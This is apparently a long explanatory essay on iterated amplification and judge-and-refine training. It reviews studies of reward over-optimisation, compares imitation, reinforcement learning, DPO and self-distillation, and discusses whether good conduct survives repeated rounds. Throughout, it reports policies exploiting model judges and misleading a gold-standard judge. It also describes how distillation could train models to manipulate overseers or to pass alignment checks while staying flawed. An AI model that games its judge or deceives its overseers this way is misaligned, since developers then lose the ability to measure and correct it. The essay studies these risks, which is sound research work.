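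Different kinds of judge can make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with specialised models at applying written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised judge's confident errors, even at high reasoning effort. Some of these errors may reflect conventions that human raters followed but the rubric didn't state, in which case every judge could follow the rubric carefully and still be wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share.

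### Over-optimisation

These studies mostly test judges on answers that nobody wrote to exploit them. Reinforcement learning puts much more pressure on a judge, because it trains the model to give more of any kind of answer that scores well. At first, the judge's score and the answers' true quality usually rise together. Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

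Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive an approximate rule for what happens in each small training step. They assume that training makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to how far the judge scored it above or below the average for that question. Then:

```
change in true quality ∝ average of
    (judge's score − judge's average score) × true quality
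```

The result is positive if the judge's scores and true quality tend to rise together among the answers the policy currently writes. The made-up figures below describe four answers to one question, early and late in training.

| | Judge's scores | True quality, in the same order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 7, 6, 4, 3 | +3.5 |
| Late | 10, 9, 8, 7 | 5, 7, 6, 8 | −1.0 |

Early on, the judge ranks the answers correctly, so training improves the policy. By the late stage, average quality has risen from 5 to 6.5, and the policy no longer makes the mistakes that the judge could easily detect. The judge is unchanged, but it misjudges most of the remaining differences between answers and gives its highest score to the worst one. Further training will make that kind of answer more common.

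In practice, the approximation often predicted improvement when quality was already falling, perhaps because some failures, such as incoherence or very long answers, appear suddenly.

Ye and Benton tested this on two tasks without answer keys. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, read an AI alignment research proposal and planned the best first experiment. In place of a human expert, a more capable model (Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories, Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans) wrote a detailed critique of each answer and scored it out of 100. The everyday judge was the same model as the policy and was given only the task and the finished answer.

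To find the possible gain, the researchers first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 gradings and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then trained the policies with the everyday judge alone. The expert's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred steps. At best, the policies gained about 3 points on stories (8 per cent of the possible gain) and 7 points on plans (39 per cent).

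Even these modest gains depended on the expert. Ye and Benton had the expert check the policy every 50 to 100 steps, and kept the last version before the expert's scores fell. Without those checks, a developer would have seen only the judge's rising scores. A fixed stopping point wouldn't have been reliable either, because the decline began at different times in runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. This training method rewarded the policy for finding the judge's weaknesses, though other methods may put less pressure on the judge.

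### Fresh expert feedback

Supporters of model judges can reply that the everyday judge in this experiment had no special training. Better rubrics, longer reasoning and fresh labels should make a judge harder to exploit. Ye and Benton's results support using fresh labels, provided the judge trains on them.

The researchers tried several ways to pass the expert's judgement on to the model judge. The easiest changed only the judge's prompt, by adding a rubric or examples of the expert's gradings. The others fine-tuned the judge on the expert's full critiques. The expert first critiqued the original policy's answers, and then critiqued the current policy's answers every few hundred steps.

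| How the judge learned from the expert | Possible gain achieved on stories | Possible gain achieved on plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics, updated during training | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Graded examples for each task | About 35% | No improvement |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | About 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100% | 100% |

Rubrics used 30 to 50 times fewer expert gradings than direct training, but most of those gradings were used to choose prompts and check for over-optimisation. Later updates hardly helped, and on plans the rubrics did no better than the original prompt. On stories, fine-tuning achieved the whole gain with about a third as many gradings as direct training, and the lighter version used about a twentieth as many. On plans, fine-tuning achieved the whole gain with about a tenth as many.

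The critiques mattered more than the scores. A judge that learned only to predict the expert's scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update, even with as many gradings as the most thorough version. A judge that learned from the critiques without the scores did as well as one that learned from both.

The timing of the feedback probably mattered too. The researchers used judges from different stages to train new policies from scratch. The first judge, trained only on critiques of the original model's answers, couldn't produce the full gain. The second and third could, and their training data also covered answers the policy wrote after training. They had more training data overall, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Still, an expert who grades only the original model's answers can't correct mistakes that appear later, which is one argument for keeping people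 involved in the judging.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar pattern with much smaller models. They trained a policy with 410 million parameters against even smaller reward models and used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human raters. In each of four rounds, the 7-billion model compared new pairs of the policy's answers, and the small reward model was retrained on its choices. Over-optimisation decreased and the policy improved, but most versions gained little after the third round, and every version still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth.

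Keeping all the earlier comparisons and adding the new ones worked best. Restarting from the original policy in each round was also safer, because a policy that had already over-optimised often failed to recover. Ye and Benton likewise found over-optimisation hard to reverse. Christiano's scheme carries the learned model from one round to the next, so it would have to avoid over-optimisation or find a way to reverse it.

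Ye and Benton's experiment is good evidence that a small amount of expert judgement can help a lot. It doesn't show how to obtain a more capable expert, because the Opus models were much more capable than the policies from the start. They designed the experiment for cases in which people can still judge the answers but can't judge enough of them. Christiano wanted an overseer that could still judge answers after people could no longer do so alone. The study also covered only two tasks, with one or two runs for each method. A language model is probably a more consistent expert than a group of people would be.

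### Rubrics and reasoning

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested the other two remedies. Their "gold-standard" judge was gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of these models gave a score directly, and others reasoned about the answer first. The researchers then used each of these judges to train policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 steps.

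The policies exploited every judge that scored answers without reasoning. By the end of training, most received nearly the maximum score from the judge they trained against, while their scores from the gold-standard judge had fallen. With larger judges, the gold-standard scores peaked higher and declined later. But even a judge with 14 billion parameters, larger than any of the policies, didn't prevent the decline, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

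Rubrics made the judges more accurate but not safe to train against, since the policies still exploited the trained judge. The gold-standard judge wrote a separate rubric for each request. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, these rubrics raised agreement with the gold standard from 42 to 61 for an untrained 14-billion-parameter judge and from 87.8 to 89.7 for a trained one.

An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge had slightly lower agreement, at 89.3, but policies trained with it kept improving according to the gold standard. High agreement on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence of how reliable a judge will be during training. For the same reason, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* argues that developers should test judges on answers from a policy trained against them.

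Reasoning helped only when the judge learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and when it reasoned at length. The most successful 8-billion-parameter judge wrote about 980 tokens (words or parts of words) before scoring an answer. Versions that wrote about 200 or 40 tokens produced weaker policies on average. Judges that practised reasoning but learned only from the scores were as easy to exploit as those that didn't reason.

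Policies trained with the best reasoning judges also scored very highly with the gold-standard judge, partly by misleading it. A more capable model can therefore be a poor measure of true quality, even when the policy never trained against it directly. Ye and Benton also defined success by a model's scores, which is a reason for caution about their results.

Both experiments suggest that a judge becomes more robust when it learns an expert's reasons as well as the expert's verdicts. This partly supports Christiano's emphasis on information, although the judges learned why the expert liked an answer rather than why the policy gave it.

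Mathematics provides the best evidence that a model judge can work as a training signal. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, Shen, Tu and Wang (2026) used a capable model to judge whether a smaller model's complete solution was right. The reward was the judge's probability of answering "yes". With a strong judge, this worked about as well as training on known answers, and better when training also included many more problems without answer keys. Combining the judge's rewards with known answers gave the best results, partly because the known answers made training more stable.

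The judge in that experiment was generally more capable than the policy and could read the policy's reasoning, so it had two of the three things an overseer needs in Christiano's scheme. The judge's aims mattered much less than they would if it were evaluating a transit plan, because whether a solution is correct doesn't depend on what anyone wants.

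## Does it matter whether the model imitates refined answers or is optimised against the judge?

It matters mainly because reinforcement learning exploits the judge's errors more than imitation does. Imitation trains the model only on text that an earlier step has already produced, while reinforcement learning can move it towards any answer the judge overrates, however rarely the model wrote such answers before. This is a difference of degree, because imitating the judge's favourite answers for enough rounds has much the same effect.

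Christiano's safety argument depends on distillation adding no unwanted behaviour, but none of the three usual ways of training on a judge's work guarantees this.

### Three objectives

In the formulas below, x is a question and y is an answer. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers x with y, where θ stands for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, minimises this loss:

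```
loss = − average of log π_θ(y*|x)
```

Here y* is the refined answer. The loss is zero if the policy always writes y* and rises as y* becomes less likely. In expert iteration, y* is the best of several answers the policy wrote. The formula doesn't include the judge's score, so an answer that barely won counts as much as an excellent one.

Reinforcement learning uses the score directly:

```
objective = average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

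KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = average of log [ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]
```

Both averages are over answers the policy writes during training. r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Developers usually maximise this objective with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also limits each update. PPO compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the answer, and stops rewarding a change once that ratio leaves a narrow range around 1.

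The objective has a known ideal solution, which Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*, restate:

```
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)
```

Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and a smaller β makes that growth steeper.

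DPO starts from the same solution and works backwards. Solving the equation for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). DPO then assumes that the judge prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Both answers have the same Z(x), so it cancels, and the loss needs no reward model:

```
loss = − average of log σ( β log [ π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ]
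                         − β log [ π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )
```

DPO and reinforcement learning therefore have the same ideal solution, provided that the judge's choices follow the assumed formula and the pairs cover the possible answers well. In practice, neither condition holds exactly. PPO keeps generating and scoring new answers, so it can find an overrated answer that was never compared with another. DPO usually learns from a fixed set of pairs and affects all other answers only indirectly.

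The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Both answers can become less likely, as long as the losing one falls faster, and the lost probability then goes to answers the judge never saw. In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) saw good and bad examples both become much less likely during long training on one fixed batch, though they used losses other than DPO's. If one answer wins every comparison, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so β slows the policy's movement but never stops it.

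### One overrated answer

Suppose the policy can give only three answers to the ibuprofen question. The draft says the combination is fine. The refined answer explains the risks and recommends a pharmacist. The third answer is long and confident, and lists several tablets as safe, one of them wrongly. The judge misses the error and scores the answers 5, 8 and 10 out of 10, but their true quality is 3, 8 and 2. The table applies the formula for the ideal policy to these made-up figures.

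| | Draft | Refined answer | Overrated answer | Judge's average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| β = 2 | 24% | 71% | 5% | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| β = 1 | 6% | 79% | 15% | 8.1 | 6.8 |
| β = 0.5 | 0% | 42% | 58% | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| β = 0.25 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 10.0 | 2.1 |

A moderate penalty gives a much better policy, since most of the probability moves from the draft to the refined answer. With a weak penalty, the policy gives dangerous advice almost every time, even though the judge gives it a perfect average score. The right β depends on how wrong the judge is about rare answers, which a developer usually doesn't know.

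Suppose the policy writes four answers, the judge picks the one it rates highest, and the policy learns to imitate the chosen answers perfectly. The judge picks the overrated answer whenever it is among the four, which happens 3.9 per cent of the time.

| Rounds of imitating the best of four | Draft | Refined answer | Overrated answer | Judge's average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
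| 1 | 13% | 83% | 4% | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 0% | 85% | 15% | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 0% | 53% | 47% | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 92% | 9.8 | 2.5 |

One round of imitating the best of n answers can make any answer at most n times as likely. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and at β = 0.25 it made the overrated answer about 99 times as likely in a single stage. But the limit on imitation multiplies with each round, so with a fixed judge and perfect imitation, four rounds of choosing the best of four answers are equivalent to one round of choosing the best of 256. Expert iteration gives the developer more chances to stop and check, but it still moves the model towards the same overrated answer.

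### Is imitation safe and reward unsafe?

A reader commenting on Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* thought that only the imitation version of the scheme was safe, and pointed out that each new model would then just be imitating a group of people. The reader asked for separate names for the imitation and reward versions.

A second thread under the post was about narrow reinforcement learning, in which a person rewards each step for how reasonable it looks. A reader asked whether the model would then create situations that made some action look especially reasonable, like a villain who stages a public threat to be seen defeating it. The reply suggested rewarding each step by V(s₁) − V(s₀), where s₀ and s₁ are the situations before and after the step and V is a person's sense of how good a situation is. If the villain's threat lowers V from 10 to 4 and its defeat restores it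 to 10, the rewards are −6 and +6, so the villain gains nothing overall.

The next objection was that over a long task these rewards add up to V at the end minus V at the start, so the model is still maximising V, which narrow training was supposed to avoid. The reply accepted this for short horizons. The aim is roughly human-level behaviour under human-level oversight, and the overseer doesn't have to rely on visible consequences to judge actions it can't understand.

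This is a reasonable defence against long schemes, and a reply in a chat is a short task. But it doesn't help with the overrated answer above, which involves no scheme. The judge misunderstands that answer without detecting its mistake. Reward over short horizons is safe only to the extent that the judge understands what it is scoring. The policies of Liu, Yu and colleagues and of Ye and Benton over-optimised on single answers, which shows how quickly that understanding can fail.

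The scheme's inventors, Christiano and colleagues, expected to go beyond imitation and use learned rewards in many applications. Christiano later commented that he usually names reinforcement learning as the intended distillation step. His comment appears under William_S's *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019), a forum post that argues that the imitation and reinforcement learning versions are more similar than they look. In the post's imitation version, the program samples many answers, asks the amplified system to rate each one, and trains the model to produce the best. In its reinforcement learning version, the model writes an answer, and training makes that answer more likely in proportion to its rating. With perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both versions produce the answer that the amplified system rates highest.

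Two commenters, Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, objected that the first version isn't really imitation. A true imitator would copy whatever the amplified system answers when asked the question directly. If that system deliberately considers only a few candidates, perhaps for safety, the imitator should copy that limit too. William_S replied that a person free to do anything may also search through every possible answer, so imitation includes the search by default. Instructions could forbid it, but a safe limited search is hard to define and might make the system less capable.

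Expert iteration with a model judge is the kind of "imitation" the commenters objected to. Constitutional AI's first stage, which imitated revisions that no judge had selected, is closer to what they meant by imitation. The distinction is therefore useful for a developer, but it concerns how much selection has gone into the training text, which the name of the loss doesn't show. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* likewise finds imitative amplification less compelling than before, partly because the line between imitation and reinforcement learning turned out to be blurry.

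Wei Dai also pointed out that long training against an overseer with exploitable weaknesses will eventually sample an answer that exploits one, and then make that answer more likely. William_S agreed and thought this applied to both versions. He hoped that the overseer might spend more computation on each answer as the number of samples grows, or reject many good answers to be sure of excluding the bad ones, but he said that both still had to be achieved. Wei Dai suggested replacing maximisation with quantilisation, which picks at random from the top-rated portion of answers. In the ibuprofen example, picking from the top 40 per cent of the original policy's answers would produce the overrated one only 2.5 per cent of the time.

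### When the model can't match its teacher

The case for imitation assumes that the model can do what its teacher does. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a person who takes three seconds to stack some blocks, succeeding 95 per cent of the time and otherwise knocking them over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over exactly as the person does. By several natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The person wants a slow success but never demonstrates one. Imitation therefore can't guarantee that the model will do only what its teacher would do, which is the guarantee that makes it attractive. Christiano concludes that falling back on maximisation is sensible, though he wanted to avoid some of its problems.

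*Just Imitate Humans?* includes a reply that an imitator would do what we want if it were trained as a good predictor, by minimising the KL divergence from the person to the imitator. The direction matters because the divergence isn't symmetrical. Suppose a robot imitates a person who fails at a stacking task 5 per cent of the time and never stacks slowly. The divergence from the robot to the person is log(1/0.05), or about 3, if the robot always fails, but infinite if it stacks slowly, so minimising it favours constant failure. Minimising the divergence from the person to the robot heavily penalises constant failure, because a robot that only fails leaves out 95 per cent of what the person does.

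The usual imitation loss minimises the divergence from teacher to student, which avoids constant failure but can add behaviour the teacher doesn't show. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates this with a teacher whose choices form two separate clusters and a student that can represent only one. Minimising the divergence in the reverse direction concentrates the student on one cluster, while the usual loss spreads it over both and puts extra probability on the space between them. A language model that half-learned two good answers about painkillers might similarly combine the drug from one with the dose from the other, which neither answer recommended.

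A model trained to imitate refined answers also copies whatever the judge overlooked. If the judge checks for accuracy and every refined answer begins by apologising for the previous version, the model will learn to apologise to users who never saw a previous version. If an accepted answer lists several tablets and one is wrong, the model learns the wrong one as readily as the right ones. Style is easier to copy than knowledge, and Song and Zheng cite earlier work in which models closely imitated a teacher's style but remained less competent than the teacher.

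Long answers pose a further problem, because the refined text contains only good beginnings and the model never practises continuing from its own mistakes. Song and Zheng give a classic result on this from robotics and control. If an imitator makes small errors at a constant rate while following its teacher's path, its total error can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the task's length, because one mistake leads to situations the teacher never entered. Asking the teacher what to do in the situations the imitator reaches improves this worst case, if the teacher can recover from the imitator's mistakes.

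*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six published arguments that an advanced imitator of humans might cause human extinction. Extinction is a much larger danger than bad medical advice, and the paper's conclusion covers models that imitate people, while a judge-and-refine loop mostly imitates other models. If the model that wrote the revisions had bad aims, an accurate copy could have them too.

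### Better training answers or DPO?

The best direct comparison of the two approaches is Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, which examines what a developer should do with an unreliable judge when the original training answers are also unreliable. In most of its tests, a small language model supplied both the answers and the judgments used to train a larger model. The larger model did better than the small one but also learned many of its mistakes.

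The researchers then spent the judge's comparisons in two ways. In the first, the judge compared pairs of the model's answers, and DPO trained the model on its choices. In the second, which they call iterative label refinement, the judge helped to improve the training answers:

1. Split the training questions into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the questions it didn't train on, so that it can't just repeat a memorised mistake.
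3. Have the judge compare each new answer with the existing one.
4. Replace the existing answer where the judge prefers the new one, up to 15 per cent of all answers in a round.
5. Train a new model on the updated answers, starting again from the original pre-trained model.

The table gives the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, with a 2-billion-parameter model as teacher and judge.

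| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO adjusted for random labelling errors | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| DPO on new answers paired with the existing ones | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Label refinement also did better in three other tests, which covered database queries, safe instruction-following, and the same mathematics problems with larger models. DPO did improve the model when the unreliable judge was replaced with one that always chose correctly, and a small β then worked best. With the unreliable judge, a small β led to over-optimisation. A large β prevented that, but it also prevented the large changes the model needed to unlearn its teacher's mistakes.

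Label refinement moved the model much further from its starting point than DPO did, even in the first round, and still made it more accurate. So distance from the reference model isn't harmful in itself, and a KL penalty is a crude safeguard because it penalises good and bad changes alike. The judge was still necessary, since accuracy fell in all four tests when Ye and colleagues replaced answers without using it.

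They repeated the experiment with workers who had one or two minutes to write each of 1,000 answers, and up to a minute each time they compared answers. One worker explained a "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another replaced this with a model's correct explanation. Label refinement again beat DPO over two rounds, though the workers accepted fewer of the model's answers in the second round.

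The results favour imitation, with some caveats. The gains in the table are only about two percentage points, and the last round lost some of them. The method also differs from DPO in several ways at once: each comparison involves only one new answer, few answers change per round, and every new model starts afresh. Restarting may explain a good part of the advantage, since Wolf and colleagues also found it safer in reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues didn't test PPO with a separate reward model, which would have been closer to Anthropic's and Moonshot's loops.

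### Letting the model teach itself with feedback

On-policy self-distillation, which became popular in 2026, combines parts of imitation and reinforcement learning. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have the model answer a question and then collect feedback, such as an error message from a program, a judge's comments or a successful attempt at the same question. The same model then rereads its answer with the feedback in view. It doesn't write a new one. At each token, it gives the probabilities it would now assign to every possible next token, and training moves the model without feedback towards them:

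```
loss = sum over t of KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_θ(· | x, f, y_<t) )
```

Here f is the feedback, y_<t is the part of the answer before token t, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. Training treats the second distribution as fixed, because otherwise the teacher could learn to ignore the feedback and match the student.

In one example, the model writes a Python function that should return the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is that n should not be included. The answer contains `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n. When the model rescores its answer in light of the feedback, only a few tokens become much less probable. If a token's probability was 90 per cent before the feedback and 10 per cent after, the training signal there is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. Where the probability doesn't change, the signal is zero. An ordinary reward would have penalised every token in the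 function equally.

| Route | Whose answers the model trains on | What the signal contains |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of refined answers | The amplified procedure's | Every token of the chosen answer |
| DPO | Usually an earlier version of the policy's | Which of two answers won |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | The current policy's | One score for each answer |
| On-policy self-distillation | The current policy's | A preference at every token, given the feedback |

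The loss trains the model to imitate a better-informed teacher. But Hübotter and colleagues prove that its gradient has the same form as in reinforcement learning, with the change in the teacher's predictions replacing the reward, and *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) derives a similar equivalence. Jin, Li and colleagues' method of training with a weak critic's advice works on the same principle.

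With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 48.8 per cent on a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2 per cent for a strong version of ordinary reinforcement learning. The method needed only a quarter as many attempts to match reinforcement learning's final score. On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was another attempt that had succeeded, it averaged 70.2 per cent against 66.6, though ordinary reinforcement learning did better in a few cases, such as biology. A program or an answer key determined success in all these tests, so the results are little evidence of how well the method works with feedback from a judge that can be wrong.

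This route is attractive for Christiano's purposes because the target is the model itself with more information, which is close to his idea of matching an amplified system. The training signal also fades once the feedback no longer changes the model's output, which leaves less room for the model to keep pushing up a score. But a mistaken critique still produces a mistaken target, and Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can give misleading guidance when it has to continue from a student's error.

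The fading signal also limits the gain. Li and colleagues argue that a teacher that never trains stops being useful once the student has absorbed the simple corrections. Their method trains the teacher to use feedback well, by rewarding it for favouring successful attempts over failed ones, and then has the student imitate the teacher. On programming and science, this did better than self-distillation with an untrained teacher. But plain reinforcement learning on correct answers was best on difficult mathematics and with models that had no earlier training as assistants.

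Chen and colleagues separate the two steps further. They first optimise a copy of the model hard on one batch of mathematics answers, with little restraint, then distil that copy into the original model under a strict KL limit. The final model did as well as the over-trained copy or better and stayed much closer to the original, so much of the copy's change was unnecessary, and distillation can evidently remove some of it. But their reward came from correct answers. If a judge overrates bad medical advice, the advice itself raises the score, so the final model would probably keep it.

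Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a more favourable case, in which the first stage of training gave a model bad habits that its abilities don't depend on. A developer who had to train a capable model on tasks that rewarded cheating could then distil it using only other tasks, where the model shows the ability without cheating. The developer would need to know which tasks those are.

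## Does good conduct survive repeated rounds?

Good conduct can survive many rounds of a judge-and-refine loop, but the loop doesn't guarantee it. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, some models kept the same traits for 20 rounds, while others went from refusing most harmful requests to complying with nearly all of them. The outcome seems to depend partly on whether each round continues from the previous model or restarts from the original, and on which side effects the training signal rewards.

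### What each round has to preserve

Christiano's inductive argument holds only if every round preserves whatever made the previous model safe. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018) that "preserving alignment" isn't a well-defined requirement, because most systems behave well only within some range of tasks and powers. A spam filter, for instance, is harmless as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages.

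Armstrong writes T[n] for the tasks that model n attempts and P[n] for the options it can choose from. He agrees that if model n behaves well on T[n] using P[n], some process could probably ensure that model n + 1 also behaves well on those tasks with those options. But another round is meant to produce a model that does more, so the induction requires model n + 1 to behave well on T[n + 1] using P[n + 1]. In the ibuprofen example, a developer might test a model on thousands of questions about painkillers and find its advice careful, but those tests would provide little evidence about how a later version would behave if it could also order medicines.

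He also doubts that a copy of the model can do a small job well without knowing the wider context. A system told to drive someone to a meeting still has to decide whether it may run over a pigeon on the way, and the answer changes if the bird is the last of its species. This is mainly a problem for Christiano's division of labour, since a judge-and-refine loop usually gives the model the whole question.

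Another of Armstrong's objections applies to both. Suppose H runs several copies of the model and stops as soon as one produces a plan that H likes. Distillation then trains the next model to reach acceptable plans quickly, and after a few rounds the model may be very good at manipulating H. If H looks for corrupted copies and rejects them, the process favours copies that appear uncorrupted, whether or not they are. Armstrong thinks any imperfect test of alignment would create the same pressure. Judge-and-refine loops ordinarily choose their training data by this kind of selection.

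Wei Dai replied that Armstrong had left out corrigibility, which roughly means being helpful while keeping the user in control. In his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*, Christiano explains that an agent with slightly wrong values would normally build successors that share its mistake. A corrigible agent may also be wrong about what its overseer wants, but it knows the overseer would want the mistake corrected, so it helps correct it. Christiano compares such systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does no harm, rather than along a balance beam. Amplification might still change a system's values, but the system would keep trying to correct the change unless it was large enough to destroy its corrigibility.

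This is a good answer to the worry that alignment has to be copied perfectly. It is a less convincing answer to the gap between T[n] and T[n + 1], because Christiano concedes that learned corrigibility is vulnerable to robustness failures. A model could be corrigible in familiar situations but not in new ones.

Armstrong (2018) raised a different difficulty in *The limits of corrigibility*, where he imagines a valet helping a billionaire choose a charity. The billionaire has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so almost anything the valet says will shape them, and it isn't clear which influences count as manipulation. In the comments, Christiano suggested asking the AI what it is trying to achieve. A manipulative system would have to lie and keep lying to stay consistent, which would be a much more blatant failure.

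Wei Dai answered that an honest AI might still mislead the user. If it overvalued certain kinds of moral argument, it could persuade the user of something false while answering every question truthfully. It would then serve the user's new values, and nothing would correct either of them. Small errors of this sort could "snowball into large amounts of value drift". Christiano agreed that corrigibility alone doesn't solve this problem, but he considered the problem a lower priority.

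A more recent forum post, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), accepts that people and a cooperative AI could fix the flaws they can see. It compares them to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. The builders will soon fix the leaks, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and for that they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. AI developers have no equivalent theory. They can train a bad behaviour away with new examples, but they often can't tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test. The post concludes that this path is almost certain to fail. That is a judgement based on its author's attempts to imagine flaws that would pass every test, but the comparison does show that Christiano's ravine analogy assumes developers can tell whether they have fixed a flaw.

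### The arithmetic of small losses

If each round keeps 98 per cent of a model's remaining good behaviour and nothing restores what is lost, 0.98ⁿ of the original good behaviour remains after n rounds. After 20 rounds, that is about 67 per cent.

Now suppose a check at the end of each round removes half of all flaws, old and new. If f is the flawed share of the model's behaviour, then:

```
f after the next round = ½ × [ f + 0.02 × (1 − f) ]
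```

In this version the losses don't compound. The flawed share settles at 0.01/0.51, or just under 2 per cent, and is already close to that after five rounds.

The result depends on which flaws the check misses. The last column of the table assumes that a quarter of new flaws are undetectable by the check, which removes half of the others each round.

| Rounds | Good behaviour left with no repair | With a check that misses flaws at random | With a check that can't detect a quarter of new flaws |
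|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 5 | 90% | 98% | 96% |
| 20 | 67% | 98% | 89% |
| 100 | 13% | 98% | 60% |

In the last case, about 9 per cent of the model's behaviour after 20 rounds would have flaws that the check couldn't find. The developer might still conclude that the model's conduct was stable, because they would find a small and fairly steady number of flaws each round.

The middle column therefore assumes that the check misses flaws at random, so a flaw missed in one round has an even chance of removal in the next. It also assumes that every round does the same damage, all flaws are equally serious, repairs break nothing, and the check keeps up as the model becomes more capable. If the check removed only a tenth of the flaws each round, the flawed share would settle at about 15 per cent.

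The assumption that the judge misses flaws at random is hard to defend when the judge is a model, because such judges share many errors with the models they judge. Christiano argues that the model's own tendency to seek correction can also repair flaws, but this would help only with flaws that the model or its overseer can recognise.

The 2 per cent loss is hypothetical, and real losses could be smaller or come in sudden jumps. They can also have different causes. A model may inherit a flaw by imitating its predecessor, or it may drift, meaning it develops a flaw its predecessor didn't show. The judge's errors may also make flawed answers more likely to win.

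### Inherited traits

If a model has a bad habit and its successor learns from its answers, the habit might get stronger with each round. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* with seven traits: a mystical and effusive tone they call "bliss", superstitious optimism, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and general misalignment. The misaligned examples included advice to put an entire work bonus into a single technology start-up. An operation is "idempotent" if repeating it changes nothing.

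Roe and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples showing one trait. This seeded model answered open-ended questions about work, health and everyday dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the original model learned to imitate the answers. That copy then wrote the answers for the next cycle. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if any model from the fourth cycle onwards scored at least 15 points above the seeded model.

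The traits mostly stayed constant or faded. Superstitious optimism grew when the seeded model was trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40. With two more seed examples, it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. With larger samples, the bliss trait lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. The few cases of amplification were hard to reproduce. When the researchers repeated the later cycles ten times from the same seeded model, superstitious optimism never grew again, although sycophancy grew in five of the repeats.

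They then had models write and learn from standalone documents to imitate, on a small scale, training on web pages that other models wrote. In tests of three of the traits, amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials. In one set of runs, misalignment grew when each model learned from 30 documents but stayed constant or faded with 50.

DPO gave a different result. In each pair, the preferred answer came from the latest model and the rejected answer from the original model, as if users consistently liked the latest model better.

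| Training method | Each cycle starts from | Usual result | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating chat answers | The original model | Trait constant or fading | A few, mostly hard to reproduce |
| Imitating documents | The original model | Trait constant or fading | 12 of 270 trials |
| DPO | The previous model | Trait growing, sometimes to an extreme | Some settings only maintained it |
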